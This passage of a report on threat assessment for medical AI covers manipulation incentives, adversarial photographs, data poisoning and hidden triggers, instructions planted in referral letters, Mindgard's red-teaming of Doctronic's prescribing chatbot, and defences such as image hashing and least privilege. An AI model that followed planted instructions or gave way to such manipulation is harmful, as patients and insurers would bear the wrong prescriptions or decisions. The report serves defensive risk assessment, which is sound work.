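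Years of experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better. About 30% had never read it. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to bring the score down to "low", which seemed right for the flaw. That judgment may well have been correct, but the score then added no information to it.

Official bodies also disagree about scores. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* compares how two US government sources scored the same flaws in medical devices. The two sources gave the same answers to all eight CVSS questions in only about 37% of cases.

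The same document gives some evidence that Coley and Chase's rubric helps. When separate teams used it to score three flaws, they agreed on the severity category of each one. But the test was very small, and MITRE, which ran the test, also designed the rubric. The FDA approved the rubric only for disclosing flaws in devices already on the market, so using it before launch goes beyond that purpose.

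The choice of scoring system also affects the decision. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that CVSS and three other systems agree little more than they would by chance. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a comparison of the same four systems on 600 flaws, which concluded that they measure different things. Some rate how bad a flaw is, while others predict whether attackers will use it. This makes the disagreement less alarming, but it also means that an institution cannot switch systems and keep the same threshold.

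These studies concern software flaws, and nobody seems to have tested whether assessors agree about motives in medical AI. They probably agree less, because motives are more open to opinion than network connections. Two people should therefore rate each threat separately, write down their reasons and then discuss the differences. When their scores differ, they have often pictured different attackers or different checks.

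The method also has to be short enough for busy people to finish. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 risk assessments but completed only eight, and lack of time prevented seven of the others. A three-point scale loses detail, but assessors cannot score reliably enough to justify a much finer one.

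### Accept, modify, limit or do not deploy

The institution should set its thresholds before anyone rates the system. MITRE and MDIC warn that people may manipulate scores to get below a limit. A manager who has already announced a launch date, for example, has a reason to lower a score from 2 to 1. The two organizations also advise against making a security score the only basis for accepting a risk.

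No formula gives the right threshold for deciding which failures to examine. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined those that scored 100 or more, partly to keep the number manageable. That is a sensible way to organise work, but a failure that scores 96 may still be unsafe.

Thresholds stated in words are easier to defend. For devices already on the market, FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) classifies the risk of harm to patients as "controlled" or "uncontrolled". An institution deciding whether to launch has more choices, and the table lists a proposed condition for each.

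| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Accept | No threat is significant. |
| Modify | At least one threat is significant, but changes before launch would bring every threat below the threshold. |
| Limit | Changes are not enough for every planned use, but no threat is significant in a narrower use. |
| Do not deploy | A significant threat remains in every worthwhile use, and patients would be better off with the present arrangement. |

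The decision includes a comparison with the present arrangement because Finlayson and his colleagues warned that withholding vulnerable algorithms could do patients more harm than good. If the insurer's clerk currently refuses half of all valid claims, a classifier that some dermatologists can fool may still be an improvement. The insurer could then launch it despite a significant threat, but a senior person should sign a written explanation and set a date for review.

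Whoever signs off on a risk should also consider who bears it. MITRE and MDIC find accepting a risk most straightforward when the organisation itself would suffer the loss. Accepting one on behalf of customers is harder, and organisations often do it without saying so. For example, a manufacturer may say only that a device "must be installed on a secure network", which leaves the hospital to deal with a threat that nobody has described. Similarly, an insurer can decide to tolerate some fraud against itself, but patients have not agreed to the unnecessary surgery that such fraud can involve.

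With the invented ratings, the insurer should not launch the mole classifier as planned, because four threats are significant. It should choose "modify" if it can have someone with no stake in the fee take the photographs and can prevent any manager from changing the classifier's strictness alone. The assessor would then rate all seven threats again, since the new photographer might also have a motive. If independent photography is impractical, the insurer could limit the classifier to sorting claims for a dermatologist who examines the patient before deciding on payment. If that is impractical too, the insurer should keep its present system unless the classifier would clearly serve patients better.

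## What can be done before launch when the risk is significant?

An institution can reduce a significant risk by changing who profits from a wrong output, who has access to the system, what evidence comes with each input, how hard the model is to fool, or what actions its output can trigger. Each measure stops only some threat actors, so the assessor should start from the threats rated significant. For the insurer's mole classifier, those were the dermatologist's three tricks (submitting the most alarming genuine photograph, submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma, and adding invisible noise) and the manager's stricter setting.

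### Changing who profits

All three of the dermatologist's tricks would be much harder if someone with no stake in the fee took the photograph. The patient would need an extra appointment, and the insurer would have to pay the photographer. The measure fails if the photographer also acquires a motive to influence the label. An imaging clinic that depends on dermatologists for referrals may want to please them, while one that works only for the insurer may learn that the insurer prefers benign labels. A flat fee per photograph, whatever the label, removes the most direct motive, but the clinic would still want to keep a large customer.

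Where a separate photographer is impractical, the insurer can use random audits and penalties. On their own, these do little to stop a dermatologist from submitting only the most alarming of five genuine photographs. But if the contract requires the dermatologist to submit every photograph of the mole, an auditor can use the camera's records to prove that leaving out the other four was a breach.

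For doctors who bend the rules to help a patient, a quick appeal to a human reviewer whenever the model denies treatment is a better measure than penalties. Appeals take up staff time, and some doctors will exaggerate to the reviewer instead, but the reviewer can question them.

To guard against deals like Practice Fusion's, a hospital can require its software vendor to disclose who else pays to influence the product. A vendor willing to take kickbacks may also be willing to hide them, so the hospital needs the right to inspect the vendor's records as well.

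### Restricting access

Identity checks stop outsiders who pose as users, as OpenEvidence accused its rivals of doing, but not the dermatologist, whose login is genuine. They are also much less useful on wards where one computer stays logged in for a whole shift.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their task requires. At the insurer, claims staff might be able to see the classifier's labels but not change its strictness. Any change to it would need approval from a second person outside the finance department, and the software would record each change. This is the main protection against the manager. It slows down legitimate changes, and it fails if both approvers report to the same executive with a budget to meet.

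Least privilege matters even more for language models that can take actions. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, argues that these models cannot inherently distinguish data from instructions. If so, a hospital cannot rely on an agent to ignore an instruction planted in a referral letter, but it can deny that agent permission to order drugs or send out records.

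To guard against data poisoning, the developer can limit who may add training examples, record where each one came from, and keep the previous version of the model in case the new one performs badly. Someone outside the training team should test each new version on cases that the team has never seen. These steps make it harder for a technician to slip in altered scans, but they also slow improvements to the model. They are less effective against a hidden trigger, because ordinary test cases will not contain it. The hospital's contract should also prohibit the vendor from changing the model without notice, since the hospital may otherwise end up using a version that nobody has tested.

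### Fingerprinting an image

Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a fingerprint, or hash, of each image at the moment of capture. For the mole classifier, it could work like this:

1. The camera takes the photograph and saves it as a file.
2. Software in the camera runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same code.
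3. The camera sends the code, the time and the patient's identifier to a register that the dermatologist cannot edit.
4. The dermatologist sends the photograph to the insurer in the usual way.
5. Just before running the classifier, the insurer calculates the code of the file it received and compares it with the one in the register.

If the codes match, the file has not changed since the camera registered it. A mismatch means the file has changed, but does not show what changed it or whether anyone meant harm. Software that compresses or resizes photographs also causes a mismatch, so the insurer has to receive the original file.

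Having each camera calculate a code for every picture and send it to a secure register is a strong defence against someone who adds invisible noise afterwards, and it doesn't rely on anyone seeing the noise. The cost is mostly in equipment, since every camera must be able to do this. Finlayson and colleagues thought health care might suit such a system because it is already strictly regulated, and proposed extending the US rules for hospital laboratories to cover it.

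The fingerprint reveals whether an image was changed after the fingerprint was calculated, but not whether the original photograph was genuine. A photograph of another patient's melanoma gets a valid fingerprint, as does one taken through a patterned lens or one of a doctored picture on a screen. An intruder who controls the computer attached to the camera can also alter the image before the software calculates the fingerprint.

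If the camera automatically records every photograph in the register, the insurer could also see that a dermatologist took five pictures of a mole and submitted only one. An auditor needs this evidence to enforce a rule against picking the most alarming one.

### Making the model harder to fool

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model with altered inputs during training, adds those inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats the process. This is meant to stop anyone who makes small changes to an input, whether the dermatologist or an intruder. The method takes extra computing and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

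Even a small drop in the detection rate can matter. If the classifier processed images of 200 melanomas a year and hardening reduced the share it detected from 95% to 93%, it would miss 14 a year instead of 10.

Adversarial training does not always noticeably reduce a model's performance on unaltered data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) reports results for models that diagnose breast cancer from measurements of cells. The undefended model had an AUC above 0.99, but small alterations to the measurements reduced it to almost zero. The adversarially trained model also scored above 0.99 on unaltered data, and the same kind of attack did not reduce its score. In a second task, predicting deaths in intensive care, the attack cut the undefended model's AUC by 0.23 and left the adversarially trained model's unchanged.

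These results offer limited reassurance. The breast cancer test used only 114 cases and was easy for every model, so it was unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy. The hardened models also used a different algorithm from the undefended ones, which may account for some of the difference. Eniolade designed the alterations on a simple substitute model and acknowledges that they may have been too weak to test the hardened models properly. An institution should therefore ask the vendor for accuracy before and after hardening, measured on the kind of images the institution will use, and for results against several attacks.

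The table shows how far the measures described so far would address the four significant threats to the mole classifier. The ratings are a synthesis.

| Threat | Separate photographer | Audits and penalties | Fingerprint | Adversarial training | Second approver for settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alarming genuine photograph | Yes | Only with a rule to submit every photograph | Only if the camera registers every photograph | No | No |
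| Another patient's melanoma | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Invisible noise | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No |
| Manager makes the classifier stricter | No | Only if auditors check refusals | No | No | Yes |

### Limiting what the output can do

An institution can also accept that some outputs will be wrong and limit the harm they can do. The insurer could let the classifier approve claims but never refuse them, and send the rest to a human reviewer. Making the classifier stricter would then give the reviewers more work, so the manager would no longer save money just by changing the setting.

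Limits on the system's authority work even when nobody has predicted the attacker's method, but the institution gives up some of the savings it bought the system for. Human review fails when reviewers see only the evidence the attacker supplied, or when they have grown used to agreeing with the software.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah provides a clear example of such limits in a working system. Its regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI, and the state temporarily stops enforcing certain rules against companies that accept conditions in return. Under this scheme, the telehealth company Doctronic may use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but the AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

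The conditions appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The table lists the main ones, with a judgement of what each one blocks and what it leaves open.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check to a federal standard | One person collecting extra refills through several accounts | A verified patient who lies |
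| Photograph of the old label or pill bottle, with a matching name | Requests with no sign of an earlier prescription | A forged label |
| Search of Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records | Most forged labels, and outdated doses | A drug that the doctor has stopped but the record still shows |
| Fixed list of about 190 drugs, with no controlled substances | Renewals of opioids and similar drugs | Drugs that few people abuse but that can still cause serious harm |
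| Doctor's review of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Mistakes that show in the information the AI collected | Facts the patient withheld, and mistakes with later patients |

Pharmacists can also see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The pharmacy records and the drug list probably protect best against manipulation, because neither depends on what the patient tells the chatbot.

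In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that testers from Mindgard had talked Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe drug recommendations. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that the company's programmes exclude controlled substances regardless of what is said in a conversation. He also told MedCity News that the Utah pilot used a structurally different system, and that text from a chatbot could not authorise a prescription.

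The reply is convincing on controlled substances if ordinary software outside the language model checks every request against the list. Even if the chatbot agreed to prescribe one, the software would then block the prescription. But Mindgard had not tested the pilot's system, and Garraghan said the company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. Both companies also have a commercial interest. Mindgard, for instance, sells tools for finding such weaknesses.

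The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concludes that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". A threat assessment mainly concerns atypical users. In this pilot, though, a patient who deceives the system will usually be the one who takes the wrong drug, which limits both the motive for deception and the harm to others.

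### What Utah's limits leave open

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. In the Doctronic pilot, much of it comes from gaps in pharmacy records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that these records show which drugs a patient collected but lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. A prescription can still look active in the records after a doctor has stopped it. A patient who wants to stay on a drug against a doctor's advice could therefore pass the identity check, send a genuine label and give the chatbot reassuring answers.

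The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage such access. It noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Most states, for example, let pharmacists give some emergency refills based on past dispensing alone. The comparison with present practice is fair, but the office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use.

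The drug list protects well against abuse and resale but less well against other harm. It originally included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. In May 2026, the office proposed removing flecainide and asking patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. For those three, it also wanted regular visits to a doctor and current laboratory results on file. The laboratory results are the better protection against manipulation, because a patient determined to get the drug can deny any bleeding.

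Human review has a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor looked at the disputed ones, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. But the doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement does not show that patients had told the truth.

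The reviewing doctors are also Doctronic's employees, and the company needs good results to extend the pilot. Doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription and passed the decision to them. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but it means a company with an interest in approvals controls how strict the system is. The state has begun an independent review, which is a sensible check.

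Doctronic also proposed feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. If it does this, patients' answers could influence later versions, and someone would have to decide which cases to exclude from training.

Doctronic faced weaker penalties than it might have. The office found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. The agreement does more to shape incentives, because it lets the state end the pilot at any time and forbids Doctronic from selling patients' data or using it for advertising, which removes one source of outside money.

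#### Review that loosens with time

After the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the prescription goes to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, health law professor Michelle Mello considers these and the pilot's other safeguards meaningful.

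Others object to the move toward less human review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor reviews every refill in the first phase, but this does not answer the objection for later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review in such pilots becomes intermittent instead of continuous.

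Loosening the review makes sense for ordinary errors, because each correct renewal is evidence that the system works. It makes less sense for manipulation, because review is strictest while few people know the system and loosens after users have had time to learn which answers it accepts. Good results from the first 250 patients are therefore weak evidence of how the next 10,000 will behave. The state could instead keep reviewing a small random share of renewals before they reach the pharmacy, for as long as the system runs, and have the reviewers contact the original prescriber.

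### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

A second Utah pilot gives AI more freedom over a much safer group of drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues initial acne prescriptions to adults. It covers only topical treatments and excludes severe acne. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from pre-approved treatment plans.

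| Type of review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Stage covering 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Doctor reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | Weekly sample |

Nolla's system moves to each less restricted stage after fewer patients, but its doctors review past cases more often. If the samples are large enough, weekly checks could expose a trick spreading among users sooner than monthly checks would.

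The bigger difference is that Doctronic can compare a request with an earlier doctor's decision and with pharmacy records. A first prescription has no such history, so Nolla depends much more on what the patient submits. The person most likely to manipulate it may be a teenager who signs up as an adult or borrows a parent's account. A doctor reviewing the same photograph might notice a young face, but could not be sure of the patient's age.

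Nolla's main protection is therefore its narrow range of drugs, which keeps the harm from a successful lie fairly low. That protection would weaken if the company added oral medicines, some of which carry much greater risks. The state should treat the expanded service as a new system and repeat the assessment.

Nolla also has a financial interest in the results. Its service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and subscribers who never get a prescription may not stay. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but agreement on ordinary cases doesn't show how the AI would handle cases where someone is trying to manipulate it.

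Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The answer also matters for security because the FDA expects manufacturers of connected devices to assess how easily an attacker could exploit those devices.

### Testing before launch

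Measures that look sound on paper may not work, so the institution should have someone try to defeat them. In this practice, called red teaming, people or programs attack a system with permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks health care applicants for a demonstration or a test version that the office can attack. Applicants whose products use generative AI must also list the attacks they have tried. For products that patients use directly, the office prefers a test version to a live demonstration, because reviewers can work at their own pace and return to anything suspicious.

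The dispute over Doctronic's chatbot shows why testers need access to the version that will go into use. Mindgard attacked a related product, so Doctronic could dismiss the results as irrelevant, and outsiders could not tell whether the company was right. Tests should also measure the consequences of an attack. Dangerous text from a chatbot is a problem, but for a prescribing system it matters more whether a prescription reaches the pharmacy.

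It is worth recruiting testers from outside security as well as security specialists. For the mole classifier, an experienced billing clerk may think of tricks that an engineer would not, such as choosing which genuine photographs to submit. The testers should play each threat actor rated as significant, using only the access that actor would have.

The institution also needs a named contact who can receive warnings and has the authority to suspend the system, which would cost very little. Mindgard told Axios that it reported the weaknesses to Doctronic's support team in January 2026 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too.

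A system that passes testing may still be insecure. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a defence has to withstand every present and future attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Red teaming is better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none are left, and changing the model can invalidate earlier results.

#### Can an AI run the audit?

Many hospitals lack the staff to test a model's security. Eniolade examined whether AI agents could do some of this testing. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for an audit, but no working code. The agent had to write and run its own programs and produce a report within 40 steps.

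The audit had four parts. The first measured how much small alterations to the inputs reduced the model's AUC. The second tested whether an attacker could tell which patients' records had been in the training data. The third checked whether the model's stated probabilities matched what happened to patients, and the fourth measured how far an input had to move towards a case of the opposite class before the prediction changed. The agent then converted each result to a score between 0 and 1 and combined them:

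Security score = 100 × (0.35 × alteration + 0.25 × privacy + 0.20 × probability + 0.20 × distance)

Eniolade ran three agents on six clinical models, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs with results close enough to the reference answers to earn full marks. GPT-4o did so in 11. Its failures included an arithmetic mistake, an empty report and sessions it ended before writing a report. The 18 runs cost about $12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $8 for GPT-4.1, or less than a dollar per audit.

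The study shows that agents can carry out an attack when given step-by-step instructions, which is useful but much less than finding an unknown weakness. Eniolade worked alone, and all three agents were older models. Newer ones might well do better, including at the harder task of devising their own attacks.

The security score is the least reliable part. It comes from another paper by Eniolade, and nobody has independently validated it. It also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A model completely fooled by small alterations would score 0 on the first of the score's four components, but perfect results on the rest would still give it 65, enough for conditional approval under Eniolade's thresholds. An insurer worried about altered photographs should look at the four results separately.

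None of the four parts would detect a photograph of the wrong patient or a manager who changes a setting. But at this price, a hospital could repeat the technical tests after every update to the model and use its human testers for attacks that depend on knowing how the clinic works.

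## Who should carry out the assessment?

The company that built the insurer's mole classifier knows which images the model was trained on and which attacks fooled it in testing, but not that the dermatologist who takes the photograph also bills for the removal. The insurer knows about the billing, but probably doesn't know how much a photograph must change to alter the model's label. Working alone, the developer would have to guess at motives, and the insurer would have to guess how easy each attack is.

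Mercolli and colleagues point out that proton therapy centres often run one-of-a-kind machines and sometimes use uncertified equipment, for which the clinic takes full responsibility. With certified products, clinics often leave the software out of their own risk assessments because they trust the certificate. That trust is reasonable for questions about the product itself, but a certificate doesn't cover how a particular clinic pays its doctors.

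### What each side has to hand over

The table lists what an assessor needs from each side. It is a synthesis of the questions in earlier sections.

| Information | Who has it | What it helps the assessor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the developer tested, with results | Developer | How easy an attack is |
| Standard models, public data and outside AI services in the product | Developer | Whether an outsider could build a close copy to practise on |
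| Who else pays the developer, and for what | Developer | Whether the developer has a motive |
| Who supplies each input, and what they earn from the output | Institution | Whether users have a motive |
| What users learn about accepted and rejected cases | Institution | How quickly they could find out what works |
| Past fraud, complaints and audit results | Institution | Which simple tricks are likely, and whether anyone would notice |
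| Planned changes to the model or its use | Both | When to repeat the assessment |

Developers and hospitals both have reasons to withhold information. A developer may fear that a list of weaknesses will reach attackers or rivals, and a hospital may not want a supplier to know where its audits are weak. A confidentiality agreement addresses most of these concerns, provided that it still lets the assessors see the material.

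### Writing it into the contract

The most detailed model clauses come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health organisations that advises the government on cybersecurity. Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes sample terms that would:

- let the customer audit the vendor on 30 days' notice, and give the vendor 30 days to fix what the audit finds
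- require the vendor to supply security test results, including results on adversarial robustness
- require 30 days' notice of planned updates, which the customer may test first and then delay or reject
- forbid the vendor from training models on the customer's data without written consent
- require the vendor to report critical incidents within two hours.

The ban on training mainly protects privacy, but it also keeps a hospital's own staff from poisoning the vendor's model.

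Two of the sample clauses could hinder an assessor. One treats security assessments as confidential and limits access to employees and contractors who need them, so a hospital could not warn another hospital about a weakness or show the results to a patient representative. The other forbids the customer from trying to extract the model, which is what a tester would do to find out whether a rival could steal it. A hospital that uses these clauses should add exceptions for authorised testing and for sharing serious findings.

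Small hospitals will struggle to get such terms from a large vendor. The guide suggests they focus on a basic set of questions. Several small hospitals buying together could probably ask for more.

In the guide's chart of responsibilities, the vendor does the threat modelling, which is the technical part of a threat assessment. The vendor, the "business owner" (the department that wants the tool) and IT security are jointly accountable for it, so each can easily assume that another has checked. Clinical leaders and billing staff are the people most likely to know how a colleague would game the system. The chart lists clinical leaders as consulted on many other tasks but not on this one, and it does not mention billing staff.

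### When the assessor has the motive

If a hospital's finance department wants AI medical coding software because it raises revenue, an honest assessment would have to list the hospital itself as a threat actor, because it could overbill the insurer by upcoding. Few finance departments would include that threat in an assessment they carried out themselves.

The coordinating council's chart does not prevent this problem. The business owner writes the justification for buying the tool and helps the security team set the tool's initial risk level, which determines how closely the hospital examines it. The guide lists coding assistance as an example of "medium" impact because people review the output. If those reviewers work for the department whose income depends on the codes, their review is weak protection against upcoding.

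An insurer faces the same conflict when it assesses a model that denies claims. So does a vendor that assesses its own product, as the Practice Fusion case showed. Institutions have three main ways to bring in someone else.

An outside assessor gains nothing from a higher bill or an early launch, and may have seen the same kind of attack at other hospitals. But the hospital chooses and pays the assessor, who may be lenient to win the next contract. Outsiders also know less about local practices, such as which clerk can change a diagnosis after the doctor has signed the note. The hospital can reduce the pressure to be lenient by having its board hire the assessor and fix the fee in advance. It can help the assessor learn local practices by allowing interviews with staff without their managers present.

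Insurers and patients can both contribute to the assessment. Insurers will readily name the ways a hospital might inflate a bill, and patients bear harms that neither the hospital nor the insurer pays for. But insurers want smaller bills, so they may describe accurate coding as gaming. They could also use what they learn about a hospital's weaknesses in the next payment dispute. Patient representatives don't have this commercial interest, but they may lack the time or training to challenge an engineer. One compromise is to ask insurers which tricks they have seen but not show them the finished assessment, and to let patient representatives help decide which harms are acceptable.

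A regulator can demand documents that a vendor would refuse to show a customer, and can compare many products. But it usually reviews a product in general, not one hospital's use of it. Regulators can also have conflicting interests. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) objects that the state office overseeing Doctronic's prescription pilot is also responsible for encouraging AI adoption. The article adds that the doctors' groups opposing the pilot may have an interest in protecting demand for their own services.

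No one on this list is both unbiased and well informed. For most tools, it should be enough if the department that wants the tool doesn't rate its risks and someone from another department adds threats from insiders to the assessment. Outside assessors are worth their cost when the tool affects the institution's income, as billing software and claims models do.

### What the law and official guidance require

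Most of the rules deal with technical weaknesses, and several leave out the software that people have the clearest financial motives to attack. The table compares the rules as of late 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Who must act | What it covers about attackers | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B and the FDA's security guidance | Device manufacturers | Weaknesses and how easily someone could exploit them | Billing and claims software |
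| The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software | Device manufacturers, voluntarily | Types of technical attack | The same software |
| EU AI Act, articles 9 and 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Foreseeable misuse, and attacks by unauthorised outsiders | Probably private insurers' claims models |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturers | Foreseeable misuse and unauthorised access | Software with no medical purpose |
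| US rule on decision support in health records | Developers of certified record software | No attackers, but disclosure of who funded a tool | Tools that the record developer does not supply |
| US Security Rule for health data | Providers, payers and their contractors | Reasonably anticipated threats to patient data | Many consumer apps, and misleading use of intact data |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals, voluntarily | Data security, with no separate topic for motives | Insurers and vendors |
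| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Health organisations, voluntarily | Technical threats, rated by likelihood and impact | In-house models and staff's personal tools, in the vendor guide |

#### American device law

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that the category includes products that consist only of software. Manufacturers of these devices must plan how they will monitor and fix vulnerabilities, show that they design securely, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components (summarised in Compliance Hub's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, 2026).

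Unlike the statute it explains, the FDA's guidance is not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The current version, which the FDA (2026) issued in February, recommends threat modelling and advises manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter data passing through them. Those assumptions help manufacturers anticipate tampering with scans or glucose readings in transit, but not a dermatologist who sends another patient's photograph over a secure connection.

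The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software is less settled. A January 2025 draft lists data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to cause errors as threats. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's "B-list" of lower-priority topics. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency's plans for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI.

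Generative AI is at an even earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. These criteria matter to a threat assessment, but they don't identify who would want the output to be wrong.

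Federal law excludes software for a health care facility's administration, including billing and claims, from the definition of a medical device. An insurer's claims model does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is not a device either. The mole classifier would probably count as a device if its maker sold it for diagnosis. Even then, the FDA would review how well it recognises melanoma, but not the insurer's decision to let the dermatologist supply the photograph.

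#### European law

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer who took this seriously would have to consider users' incentives, which the article does not mention. Article 15 is more specific about attacks. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance, and names data poisoning and adversarial examples.

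The article's main security duty uses the word "unauthorised", but a dermatologist with a contract and a login is an authorised user. The duty therefore does not clearly cover the most likely attacker of the mole classifier, so Article 9 has to cover that risk.

The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. It also counts AI as high-risk when used for emergency triage, public bodies' decisions on eligibility for health care, or risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. It does not list private insurers' handling of claims, so a model that only approves or refuses claims may not count as high-risk.

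The Act, as adopted in 2024, set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The first original date has passed, so a developer should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

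The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to manage risks from foreseeable misuse, to take information security into account when developing software, and to specify what protection a device needs against unauthorised access. Like the FDA's rules, it covers only products with a medical purpose.

#### Health records and health data

The American rule on decision support in health records comes closest to addressing motive. Since the start of 2025, developers of certified record software have had to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including who funded a tool's development. A hospital could use this information to spot a deal like Practice Fusion's, if the developer answers honestly. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements for AI. Hospitals would then have to rely on their contracts to get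 this information.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health data, requires providers, insurers and their contractors to analyse risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. They must also protect the data against reasonably anticipated threats. An insurer must therefore secure the records its claims model reads. But the rule defines integrity as freedom from unauthorised alteration, so a doctor who picks the most favourable of several true codes has not violated it. In January 2025, regulators proposed a stricter version that would require a written inventory of technology.

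Some states regulate insurers' decisions directly. Since January 2025, for example, California law has allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law limits what an insurer can do by making its model stricter, but does not require anyone to assess manipulation.

#### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, released joint AI guidance on 17 September 2025. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) lists local testing and monitoring among the recommendations. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, also lists data security, reporting of safety events and assessment of bias, and notes that the guidance is not binding.

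In 2026 the coalition followed with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the certification evaluates an organisation's governance, not individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital could still have a mole classifier that anyone can fool, because the certificate shows at most that the hospital has a sensible process for asking about that risk.

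The coordinating council's guidance covers more kinds of software than device law does. Its vendor guide covers billing tools, and its examples of "high" impact include fraud detection that automatically denies claims. The council recommends finishing threat modelling before launch and using the results in the decision to go live. It also advises organisations to treat an AI agent as a new kind of insider, since an agent with too much access to patient records can do as much damage as a compromised employee.

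The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) provides a form listing eight threats, such as a crafted radiology image that causes a missed finding. The assessor fills in the likelihood, impact, controls and remaining risk. The form has no column for who would craft the image or why, so it is hard to see how the assessor could choose between "low" and "high" likelihood. A hospital could fix this by adding columns for the threat actor and the motive.

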